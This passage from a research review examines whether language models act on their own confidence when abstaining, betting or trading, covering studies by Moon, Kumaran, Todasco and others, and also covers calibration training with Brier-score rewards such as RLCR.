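Arithmetic is only part of the problem. When Moon replaced the question and answer with a general description of a quiz, the average rose to 0.18, and the three Tulu 3 versions scored between 0.30 and 0.51. When given a real question and their own answer, the same three scored between 0.03 and 0.05. Apparently they can partly apply the rule in the abstract but fail to apply it when they have an answer ready to give.

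Of the other models, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 with a real question, on a smaller set of 20. But in the table of abstention rates, neither changed its behaviour much when t rose and the prompt didn't supply a probability. Both models can compare a given probability with a threshold, but they don't seem to generate a probability for their own answers and compare that with the threshold.

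### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model has a usable confidence signal but doesn't act on it, a separate program can do so by returning only the answers whose confidence is above t. Wang and colleagues did this with stated percentages. Moon did it with P(True), after using questions with known answers to convert each value to the actual share of right answers.

The next table compares this program with the models' own decisions when the prompt contained the "I abstain" line. The figures are averages over the 12 versions.

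| t | Coverage: own decisions | Coverage: program | Right when answering: own decisions | Right when answering: program | Score: own decisions | Score: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

The program applies t mechanically, so its coverage falls as t rises, as it should. When t is 50%, the program scores clearly higher than the models, mostly because it answers questions that they declined for no good reason. The difference is within the margin of error at 75% and tiny at 90%.

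These results depend on recalibrating with questions of the same kind as the test. When Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, the program answered 29% of questions at t = 75% and scored below a model that never answers. It also scored 0.071 below the models' own decisions with the "I abstain" line. With P(True) recalibrated on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still scored 0.104 above those decisions at t = 50%.

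The likely reason is that the same P(True) goes with a lower share of right answers on PopQA than on TriviaQA, so a conversion that works on TriviaQA overrates the model's answers on PopQA. Skipping the recalibration does not solve this, because a threshold on raw P(True) scored 0.10 below never answering at t = 75%. An external threshold always lets a user control how often the model answers, but whether those answers are right often enough depends on having labelled examples that resemble the user's questions.

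### Evidence that models use their confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each rewritten with four options. In the first round the models had to pick an option, and the researchers recorded the token probability of the choice, recalibrated on other questions. In the second round the models could also abstain by picking a fifth option.

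GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence from the first round helped predict which ones. A 10-point increase in confidence made abstaining about 12 points less likely. The question's difficulty, its subject matter and the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia were much weaker predictors. The researchers measured confidence before the model had the option to abstain, so the measure can't simply be a by-product of the decision.

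They then tried to change confidence directly in Gemma. They recorded the model's internal activity on 25 questions where its confidence was high and 25 where it was low, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident. The model abstained about 28% of the time without intervention, 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest push away from it.

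This shows that an internal signal controls abstention, but it is less clear that the signal is a belief about being right. The researchers selected the high-confidence and low-confidence questions using the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstaining option, so the direction they found may partly represent a general readiness to answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they measure that shift with the same gap. A model that always picks the most probable option abstains exactly when the gap is negative, so a change in the gap is nearly a change in the decision itself.

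The last experiment is the most relevant to stated stakes. The prompt told each model to estimate its chance of being right without writing it down, to answer if the estimate was above a threshold t, and otherwise to abstain by choosing option 5, which meant asking an all-knowing "oracle" model for advice. The researchers varied t from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as t rose, and at any given threshold they abstained more when their first-round confidence was lower.

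The models didn't follow the threshold exactly. A model that is 80% confident should switch from answering to abstaining at t = 80%. DeepSeek came close, with a switching point of about 76%, but Gemma's was about 54% and GPT-4o's about 46%. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at t = 10%. Even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so the model should have answered all of them.

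The choice of models and prompts also favours a positive result. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o produced almost no abstention in Gemma until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one with the most abstention at t = 100%. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second round. The experiment shows that some models can use a stated threshold when given a suitable prompt, but not that they usually do.

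*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) falls between the two camps. The prompt states the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and tells the model to score as high as possible. The four main settings award 1 point for a right answer and deduct 8 or 4 for a wrong one, or award 8 or 4 and deduct 1. If a refusal earns nothing, answering is the better choice when confidence is above 89%, 80%, 11% and 20%, respectively. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so a rational model would never refuse in the last two settings. According to Moon's summary, frontier models refused more as the penalty grew but fell short of the best policy. They chose better when the prompt presented the decision by itself, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. This fits Moon's result that some models apply a threshold better when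 there is no question to answer.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a prompt that asks for the model's confidence, announces the payoffs for answering and abstaining, and adds guidance on truthfulness and humility. The model is then made to guess on every question it declined, which shows whether it held back answers that would have been wrong or merely answered less. The prompt lowered the share of wrong answers among those the model chose to give by getting it to abstain on questions it was more likely to get wrong.

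The combination makes it hard to know how much the payoffs contributed. According to Moon, the reward for abstaining had far more influence in I-CALM than the penalty for errors. This suggests that the models weren't calculating expected scores, because a model that maximised its expected score would respond the same way to a larger reward and a larger penalty whenever they led to the same t. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more to the models than how much it earns.

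### Why the experiments disagree

The conflicting results both include GPT-4o, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. GPT-4o never abstained on MedQA, even with a penalty of 100 points, but it abstained on about a fifth of the GPQA questions at the same penalty. In the experiment with the oracle, it abstained on almost half of the questions at a threshold of 10%.

Wording probably explains much of this. Kumaran et al. stated the threshold itself, told the model to compare its confidence with it, and described abstaining as a way to get expert help. Wang et al. and Mohamadi et al. stated only the penalty, so the model had to work out that losing 100 points for an error means it should answer only when at least 99% sure. It also had to decide to leave a question unanswered, which its training may have discouraged. Asking for expert help is an easier choice because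 the question still gets an answer.

Abstention also depends on the task. Mohamadi and colleagues saw the most abstention on GPQA, where the models answered between 24% and 74% of questions correctly. They suggest that models detect their uncertainty more easily when questions are difficult. Difficulty can't be the main factor, though, because Humanity's Last Exam is harder than GPQA and the models in Wang and colleagues' study answered nearly all of its questions.

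Larger models seem to respond more to stated stakes, at least within a family. In Moon's test with a supplied probability, responsiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.25 between the 7-billion and 32-billion versions of OLMo 2, and from 0.15 to 0.46 between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. On factual questions similar to those Kalai and colleagues used, Moon's small models abstained no more when t was 90% than when it was 75%. The four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more as t rose.

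Researchers also count abstentions differently. In multiple-choice questions, an abstention is clear because the model picks the abstaining option. In free text, a model may write two sentences about a topic and never commit to an answer. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted such replies as abstentions. Under the rule without the extra line, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence and another 7.7% avoided answering without saying so. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly all abstentions were undeclared, so a program that searched for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost none and would have counted the rest as answers.

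These results may not describe the best current models. The newest systems in Wang and colleagues' study appeared in December 2025, Moon's models have at most 32 billion parameters, and there seem to be no published tests of frontier models released since mid-2026. Some newer models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Omniscience, are clearly more selective about which questions they answer. But a low error rate under one penalty could reflect a fixed level of caution, as with OLMo 2 32B. Only a test with several penalties would show whether the model adjusts to the stakes.

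### When a model's words and choices differ

A model can report 95% confidence and then abstain at t = 75%, or report 60% and answer at t = 90%. If staked choices reflect a model's confidence more honestly than its reports do, the choices should better separate right answers from wrong ones in such cases.

Models' decisions about whether to answer often conflict with their stated confidence. Moon compared the answer rate on questions where stated confidence was above the threshold t with the rate where it was below. A consistent model would answer all of the first group and none of the second, a difference of 100 percentage points. The actual difference was about 6 points. In Wang and colleagues' table, the three models' decisions matched their stated confidence less than half the time when penalties were high.

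In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a model's stated confidence is a better guide to whether it is right than its choice to answer or abstain. This is true almost by default, because a model that answers nearly every question makes the same choice whether it is right or wrong, while its stated percentages at least vary. The scores exaggerate the advantage of using stated confidence, because on Humanity's Last Exam most of the gain came from abstaining more often and could have been achieved by abstaining at random.

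Moon's small models have the opposite fault. The released versions of OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 stated 90% or more for 93% and 99% of their answers, respectively, so their percentages do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. Moon therefore compared the models' choices with P(True), a self-assessment that the model doesn't write out. For each model, Moon dropped the answers with the lowest P(True), matching the number of questions on which the model had abstained. Under the rule without the extra line, dropping answers this way kept about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than the model's own choices did.

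That average covers results ranging from 29 fewer to 19 more, depending on the model version. It also varies between 1 and 15 depending on how questions are treated when the model changed its answer between prompts. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, the answers P(True) selected were right 2 to 4 points more often than those the models selected, a difference within the margin of error. Another self-assessment, in which the model says in advance whether it knows the answer, did slightly worse than the models' own selections, also within the margin of error. Moon calls these comparisons fragile, which seems right.

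Figures in Kumaran and colleagues' study suggest that GPT-4o's choices about when to abstain were hardly better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. It was right on 63.7% of questions when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it answered 43.4% of them and was right on 69.1% of those. If its answers had stayed the same, about 60% of the ones it withheld would also have been right, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55. This estimate is rough because the model's preferred option changed on nearly a fifth of the questions. The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct option, which may have led the model to abstain for reasons other than low confidence.

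In all four models, including GPT-4o, verbal confidence (the percentage the model stated) separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the recalibrated token probabilities did. Each measure still helped predict abstention after the researchers controlled for the other. The decision to abstain therefore seems to reflect the information in the stated percentage and some that the percentage leaves out, but it was not clearly more accurate than the percentage.

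In the Delegate Game of *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), a model either answers a question or delegates it. After controlling for visible signs of difficulty, these decisions mostly tracked the spread of the model's token probabilities more closely than its self-reported confidence did. This suggests that choices can reveal an internal signal that self-reports obscure. But this comparison doesn't show that the decisions track correctness, because a model can put most of its probability on a wrong answer.

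There is no good evidence yet that staked choices predict correctness better than stated confidence. A user who wants only answers with more than 90% confidence shouldn't rely on stating a penalty for errors in the prompt. It is safer to collect a confidence score for every answer, check how well the scores match accuracy on labelled questions of the same kind, and apply the threshold outside the model. Comparisons so far have also favoured stated confidence, because a choice between answering and abstaining has only two values, while a percentage can rank answers more finely. A fairer test would let the model decide how much to stake.

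## Betting games as tests of confidence

In a betting game, a model starts with a bankroll of play money, chooses how much to stake on each answer, learns which bets it won, and bets again with what it has left. A stake can take thousands of values, so stakes could rank answers by confidence as finely as stated percentages do. But a large stake is a sign of confidence only if the rules reward staking more on answers the model is more sure of, and the model bets that way.

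### Wagers before language models

Psychologists have used bets to test whether people are aware of what they know. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, asked participants to make a judgement and then bet a small or a large sum on it. One participant, GY, had damage to his visual cortex and reported seeing nothing in part of his visual field. He still judged correctly about 70% of the time whether a pattern had appeared there, but he placed the large bet on only about half of his correct answers. The researchers concluded that he was largely unaware of his success.

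Schurger and Sher objected in 2008 that people who dislike losing may bet small even when they are fairly sure. At even odds, someone who minds losing a pound twice as much as they enjoy winning one should place the large bet only when their chance of being right is above 67%, rather than the 50% that would apply if they weighed gains and losses equally. Dienes and Seth (2010), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, compared bets with verbal confidence in a task where people judged whether strings of letters followed hidden rules. The bets were no more sensitive than verbal confidence to what people knew, and they also depended on each person's aversion to risk.

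The best-known wagers by a machine are those of Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Players on the show sometimes have to choose a stake before they see the clue. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2013) explains that Watson estimated its chance of being right from its record in the category, then used the scores to work out which bet gave it the best chance of winning the match. At the end of the first game, it staked $947 of more than $36,000 on a clue about US cities and wrongly answered "Toronto". Watson had chosen the stake before it saw the clue, and it had a large lead to protect, so the small bet is not evidence that it doubted its answer. Its confidence in a particular answer was a separate number, which its engineers could read directly.

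### Three models bet on six others

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether betting makes language models better forecasters and reveals how sure they are. Six models first answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, such as whether 9,835,109 is prime. Three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) then predicted whether each of the six had answered each question correctly. The predictors saw the question and a short description of each model, but not its name.

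Each forecaster completed three runs with bets and three without, which gave 5,400 predictions in each condition. A run had four rounds, each with 25 questions and 150 predictions. After each of the first three rounds, the forecaster learned which answers had been right. In the betting runs, it started with 1,000,000 "LLMCoin" and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Total stakes in a round could not exceed the current bankroll. The forecaster was instructed in the prompt to finish with as many coins as possible.

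Predictions were right 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without. With only nine runs in each condition, a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = .089). Accuracy rose from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last with bets, and from 79.4% to 82.3% without. That difference in improvement was statistically significant (p = .011), but nearly half of it came from the betting runs' lower accuracy in the first round, before any forecaster had seen a result.

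Forecasters could also improve without judging individual questions any better. Four of the six models answered between 90% and 97% of the questions correctly, and the other two 38% and 22%. A forecaster who always predicted "right" for the strong models and "wrong" for the weak ones would have been right 86.2% of the time, well above the average in either condition. Forecasters came closer to this rule when they bet, predicting success for the two weak models 31% of the time, compared with 48% without bets. The prompts also differed in more than the stakes, since one addressed "a careful forecaster" and the other "an expert gambler".

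Todasco considers the stakes themselves the main finding, because larger bets were right more often.

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–39,999 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

### What the stakes can mean

Under these rules, stakes show which predictions a forecaster ranks highest, but they can't be converted into probabilities. Ten bets of 100,000 coins use up the starting bankroll, so a forecaster that maximises its expected winnings should bet almost all its coins on its ten surest predictions and the minimum of one coin on each of the other 140. If it is 99% sure of fifty predictions, forty of them still get one coin, so a small stake doesn't necessarily mean low confidence.

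The forecasters instead spread their coins more widely, as a cautious gambler would. Their average bankrolls at the start of the four rounds (1.0, 1.5, 2.6 and 4.3 million) would have paid for about 94 maximum bets per run, or roughly 850 in all, but only 170 bets reached 40,000. Todasco compares Qwen to a gambler using the Kelly stake, but the simple Kelly formula doesn't recover a probability here either, because 150 bets compete for the same coins. For a bet of 40,000 from a bankroll of a million, it would imply a belief of 52%, but bets of that size were almost always right.

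The table also mixes the effects of confidence and time. Bankrolls grew from round to round, which allowed larger stakes, and accuracy rose over the same rounds. Suppose a forecaster with average accuracy could not tell which of its predictions were better and always spread its whole bankroll evenly. It would have staked about 6,700 coins per prediction in the first round, 10,000 in the second, 16,000 in the third and 27,000 in the fourth. Its smaller bets, in the first two rounds, would have been right 77% of the time, and its larger bets, in the last two, 86%. This nine-point gap is most of the difference between the two middle rows of the table.

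AUROC gives a rough measure of how much the stakes add. It is 0.62 when calculated from the four bands in the table and 0.58 when the predictions are ranked by round number alone.

Final bankrolls show whether forecasters bet more on the predictions they got right. The next table compares each forecaster's final bankroll with what it would have won, at the same accuracy, by spreading its whole bankroll evenly in every round.

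| Forecaster | Average final bankroll | Final bankroll with even stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Expert | 6.3 million | 7.3 million |
| Mistral Large 2 | 5.5 million | 6.6 million |
| Qwen 3 Max | 8.2 million | 7.2 million |

Only Qwen did better than it would have by staking the same amount on every prediction. Grok and Mistral may have left coins unstaked, so their shortfall doesn't prove that they distributed their stakes badly. The best evidence that stakes can reflect confidence comes from the first round of one Qwen run, when growth in the bankroll can't have affected the result. Qwen was right on 76.7% of its predictions but doubled its money, so nearly all its coins must have been on correct ones. But in another run, it began by staking one coin on every prediction.

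The forecasters in the control condition answered only yes or no, so the experiment can't show that betting reveals more than asking for a percentage. Todasco points out that a plain "yes" looks the same at 55% confidence as at 95%, but a stated percentage would also distinguish the two. A third condition that asked for percentages would have allowed this comparison with little extra effort.

Betting also gave the models more ways to fail. In three runs, the stakes exceeded the bankroll by about 0.2%. Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the three forecasters in the original plan, never finished a betting run, and Qwen replaced it.

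### Bets in debates

A debate offers a simple check on confidence because only one side can win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), ten models took part in 60 policy debates and privately wrote down a "bet" from 0 to 100 in each round, which the researchers read as a probability of winning. The average bet rose from 72.9 at the start to 83 in the final round, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides bet at least 75.

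These probably weren't bets in the usual sense. The published instructions to the debaters contain no rules for what a bet could win or lose. Payoff rules appear only in the prompt for a separate model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared the bets with the debaters' private notes. Those rules don't reward a debater for betting its true confidence. If a debater assumes that larger bets win more, it should bet 100 even if it thinks its chance of winning is only 51%. In one published transcript, a debater bets the maximum for the sake of the gain. If two debaters reasoned this way and each put its own chance at 51%, their beliefs would conflict only slightly, but their bets would make both look certain of winning.

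The averages were well below 100, so most debaters probably treated the number as a probability. If so, the study is good evidence of overconfidence, but its bets were effectively verbal confidence ratings.

### Bets and stated probabilities on the same cases

Very few studies ask a model for both a bet and a probability on the same cases, and most of those only let the model accept or refuse a bet of a fixed size. Early results were poor. *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?* (2022) found that language models not trained on bet questions could not choose sensible bets, even when the researchers judged the choices by the models' own beliefs. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and a Mistral model gave both a confidence score and fair betting odds for their answers. Only GPT-4o's odds were significantly associated with accuracy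 or with the confidence score. With a shorter prompt, GPT-4o offered odds of 1:1, which imply 50% confidence, for 81% of its answers.

Recent models are much more consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model stated a probability and made 13 decisions, each in a separate prompt. Four of the decisions were bets that won 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if an event happened and lost one point if it didn't. A model that maximises its expected points should accept these bets when it thinks the event is more than 33%, 20%, 10% or 5% likely, respectively. Other prompts gave the same thresholds directly or as penalties for errors.

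The weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this, so it isn't necessarily irrational, but it means a refused bet understates the model's stated belief. The effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. In those models, a single stated probability also predicted the other responses more than 90% as well as all the rest of the model's responses combined. A bet adds little information if the stated probability already predicts it.

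*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from the threshold at which its decisions switch, and compares it with the belief the model reports under a proper scoring rule. The two beliefs were closer in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 than in Llama 4 and in Qwen 3.6 without extended reasoning.

Agreement between words and choices doesn't show that either is accurate. A test of accuracy has to check whether the choice helps predict the true outcome beyond what the stated probability already predicts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on medical diagnoses in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that one could not influence the other. If the stated probability contained all of the model's relevant information, adding its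 decision would not improve a prediction of the patient's true condition. Adding the decision did improve the prediction, so the stated probabilities left some information out, but the improvement was small for the strongest models. They made no assumption about the models' preferences, because it is hard to make a simulated reward credible to a model.

There is also evidence that a model's stated confidence and its choices when something is at stake can share the same error. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted this decision considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The stated confidence and the decision may therefore both reflect the model's commitment to its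 answer, and a bet would too if it draws on the same signal.

None of these studies had a model choose a stake and state a probability for the same answers, then compared how well the stakes and the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. Researchers could make this comparison with Todasco's protocol by asking for the probabilities in a separate conversation. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) takes a similar precaution, collecting five probability estimates with a prompt that mentions no actions or payoffs, then comparing their average with the model's bets and contracts.

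### Trading on prediction markets

Prediction markets replace the experimenter's odds with a price set by traders, so a ticket that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an event happens implies a probability of about 60%. Several projects now let models trade on such markets or simulate their trades. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), models trade with real money and decide for themselves when to buy and sell. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replays past trading, including fees. Its language-model agent traded aggressively and lost heavily, while an agent that traded at random lost less, mainly because it traded little.

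*TruthTensor* (Shahabi, Graham and Isah, 2026) describes the largest of these projects. The project ran for 30 days from 12 December 2025 on Polymarket, a large prediction market, with eight models and more than 500,000 agents built on them. All eight models lost money overall. The table shows four of them, with the loss per agent calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Total loss | Agents | Loss per agent |
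|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.6 million | 57,656 | $45 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | $4.0 million | 108,281 | $37 |
| GPT-5.1 | $6.6 million | 59,257 | $111 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $14.3 million | 73,095 | $195 |

Gemini had the smallest total loss, but Kimi lost the least per agent. Neither figure is a good measure of confidence, because the prompt restricted how the agents could bet. An agent with $6,000 had to stake between $100 and $200 on each trade, so it could bet at most twice as much when it was most confident as when it was least confident. It also had to return exactly 30 decisions each time, though these could include "hold". The agent was instructed to sell any position that fell by 5%, so if it bought at 50 cents, it had to sell at 47.5 cents even if it still estimated that the event was 80% likely.

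### Why profit is a poor measure of confidence

A trader's profit depends on how its belief compares with the price. A model that is 95% sure of an event should bet against it when the ticket costs 97 cents. If it agrees exactly with the market, it has no reason to trade, however sure it is. A large stake on a market therefore signals disagreement with other traders, while at Todasco's fixed even odds it could at least signal confidence.

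Profit also depends on the size of each stake, so a more accurate forecaster can lose money to a less accurate market. In the example below, all three events happen. The model either bets $100 each time or bets in proportion to the gap between its forecast and the price.

| Event | Market price | Model's forecast | Market's Brier score | Model's Brier score | Profit from $100 bets | Profit from proportional bets |
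|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.04 | +$100 | +$150 |
| 2 | 90% | 85% | 0.01 | 0.02 | −$100 | −$5 |
| 3 | 90% | 85% | 0.01 | 0.02 | −$100 | −$5 |
| Total | | | 0.27 | 0.09 | −$100 | +$140 |

The model's forecasts are much more accurate overall, but with equal bets two small disagreements cost more than one large disagreement earns. To see why proportional bets avoid this, let m be the market price and q the model's forecast, and suppose the model buys q − m tickets, or bets against the event if that number is negative. Each ticket gains y − m, where y is the outcome, so the profit is

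(q − m)(y − m) = ½[(m − y)² − (q − y)² + (q − m)²].

The first two terms in the brackets are the market's Brier score minus the model's. The last term is never negative, so a model with a better Brier score than the market must make a profit over the same set of events. This assumes that there are no fees and that the model's trades don't move the price.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) establishes a general equivalence between accuracy and profit for a "proper" betting strategy. Of the strategies tested on thousands of archived AI forecasts, only this one reliably turned accuracy into profit. A Gemini 3 agent using it on Kalshi returned 24.2%, after trimming, over 26 trading days. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it covers only 129 markets.

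*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster fixed and changed only the rules for choosing trades, sizing them and limiting risk. The trading results changed materially, though the sample was modest. A difference in profit between two models may therefore come entirely from how they trade.

Luck adds a lot of noise to betting results. Suppose an event is 55% likely, and a ticket that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents. A $100 bet on it gains $10 on average, but each bet wins or loses $100. A trader would need about 400 independent bets like this before the expected profit was twice its standard error. Real advantages over a busy market are probably small. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that an agent can improve on a well-calibrated market's Brier score by only about 0.01 to 0.03.

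*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes its questions from Polymarket but scores the answers with the Brier score instead of profit. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports the Brier score, expected calibration error and market return. The leading models it tested had Brier scores similar to the market's but better calibration and returns, so a reader's impression of them would depend on which measure they saw.

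A benchmark can remove the effect of trading style by having a program place the bets. In the simulated market of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), an agent bets when its stated confidence is above the price, and a formula sets the stake, as a share of the agent's wealth, equal to the difference between the two. This makes the agents' profits easier to compare, but the stake adds no information about confidence beyond the number the model already stated.

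## Training models with scoring rules as rewards

A training reward changes the model, so a scoring rule used as the reward can shape the model's reports even if the model never tries to maximise a score. The points and coins in prompts and betting games are only text, and losing them does not change the model.

In reinforcement learning, the model receives a question and writes several responses, each with an answer and a stated confidence q. A program checks each answer against the answer key to get the outcome y, then calculates a reward. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. The whole process repeats with thousands of questions.

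The table compares two rewards for four hypothetical responses to one question. The correctness-only reward is y. The other is y − (q − y)², which subtracts the Brier penalty from y.

| Response | Correctness-only reward | Difference from average | Reward with Brier penalty | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% confident | 1 | +0.50 | 0.99 | +0.78 |
| Right, 50% confident | 1 | +0.50 | 0.75 | +0.54 |
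| Wrong, 30% confident | 0 | −0.50 | −0.09 | −0.30 |
| Wrong, 90% confident | 0 | −0.50 | −0.81 | −1.02 |

With the Brier penalty, training pushes hardest against the confident mistake.

A model has to learn calibration from many questions that look similar to it, because its answer to any one question is either right or wrong. Suppose it is right 60% of the time when its reasoning leaves two plausible answers. Reporting 90% in those cases earns 0.27 on average, while reporting 60% earns 0.36, so training gradually moves its reports towards 60%.

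### RLCR

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method of this kind, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and then states its confidence as a number. The reward is y − (q − y)², which, like the random-threshold bet, favours both giving the answer most likely to be correct and reporting confidence honestly.

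In the main experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Answering a HotpotQA question requires combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers supplied both paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, and added irrelevant paragraphs so that each question came with eight. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six datasets it had not trained on, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

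| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: ECE | AUROC | Brier | Unfamiliar datasets: ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Correctness-only training, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, with separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Same, with linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
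| Same, with token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy only slightly on HotpotQA, where the model got 62.1% of the questions right, compared with 63.0% after correctness-only training. On the unfamiliar datasets, the RLCR-trained model was more accurate, at 56.2% compared with 53.9%.

The correctness-only model's stated confidence was almost useless. It was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions, and its ECE, Brier score and AUROC are what it would have got by reporting 100% confidence every time. Most of RLCR's improvement in Brier score could have come from replacing near-certainty with an average. A model that is right 62% of the time and always reports 62% confidence has a Brier score of about 0.235, which accounts for roughly five sixths of the drop from 0.37 to 0.21. The AUROC of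 0.69 shows that RLCR also trained the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but only moderately well. The missing paragraphs may have helped, because they gave the model a visible reason for doubt that ordinary questions often lack.

### Was the reward necessary?

A developer could instead leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate model to judge its answers. The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. It was nearly as good as RLCR on HotpotQA, but it roughly doubles the size of the system. The linear probe, which calculates a probability from the answering model's internal activity, needs much less compute but was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

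Token probabilities separated right HotpotQA answers from wrong ones better than RLCR's reported confidence did. But the probabilities were far too high, so their ECE was poor. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually reaches an answer during its reasoning, so it assigns very high probabilities to the words of that answer when it writes them. Recalibrating these probabilities on questions with known answers might have made them competitive on HotpotQA. Token probabilities did less well on unfamiliar datasets, where RLCR's advantage in discrimination was clearest.

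A second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, was less favourable to RLCR. Its AUROC on mathematics was 0.67, against 0.78 for the classifier, and both had an ECE of 0.10. Showing the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR raised its AUROC to 0.78 and cut its ECE to 0.08. But this version got 43.8% of questions right on unfamiliar datasets, less than the untrained model's 47.8%.

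The researchers also checked whether RLCR works only because the prompt makes the model discuss its uncertainty. Adding that discussion to the correctness-only model reduced its HotpotQA ECE from 0.37 to just 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and a developer who wants short responses can drop the discussion and still keep much of the improvement.

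### Quadratic and logarithmic rewards

Wu and colleagues derived the same reward as RLCR by averaging over confidence thresholds, and used it to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They also tried a logarithmic version, capping confidence reports near 0% or 100% to keep the penalty finite.

The next table gives results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Smoothed ECE avoids sorting the answers into fixed groups.

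| Training and source of confidence | Smoothed ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training, stated | 0.330 | 0.787 | 59.0% |
| Correctness-only, stated | 0.223 | 0.877 | 70.5% |
| Brier reward, stated | 0.032 | 0.955 | 75.5% |
| Logarithmic reward, stated | 0.075 | 0.894 | 70.1% |
| Correctness-only, critic | 0.070 | 0.909 | 70.2% |

The Brier reward did best on all three measures, but this isn't a clean comparison of the two scores. The researchers used a different training algorithm for the logarithmic reward because that algorithm was more stable, and 30 problems are too few for a five-point difference in accuracy to mean much.

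PPO, the algorithm used for the other runs, also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that a response will earn. When the reward depends only on correctness, this prediction is an estimate of the chance that the response is right, and the critic learns it by minimising squared error. A developer who already uses PPO therefore gets a confidence score with almost no extra work. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems, the critic had a better Brier score than the stated probabilities, 0.141 against 0.161.

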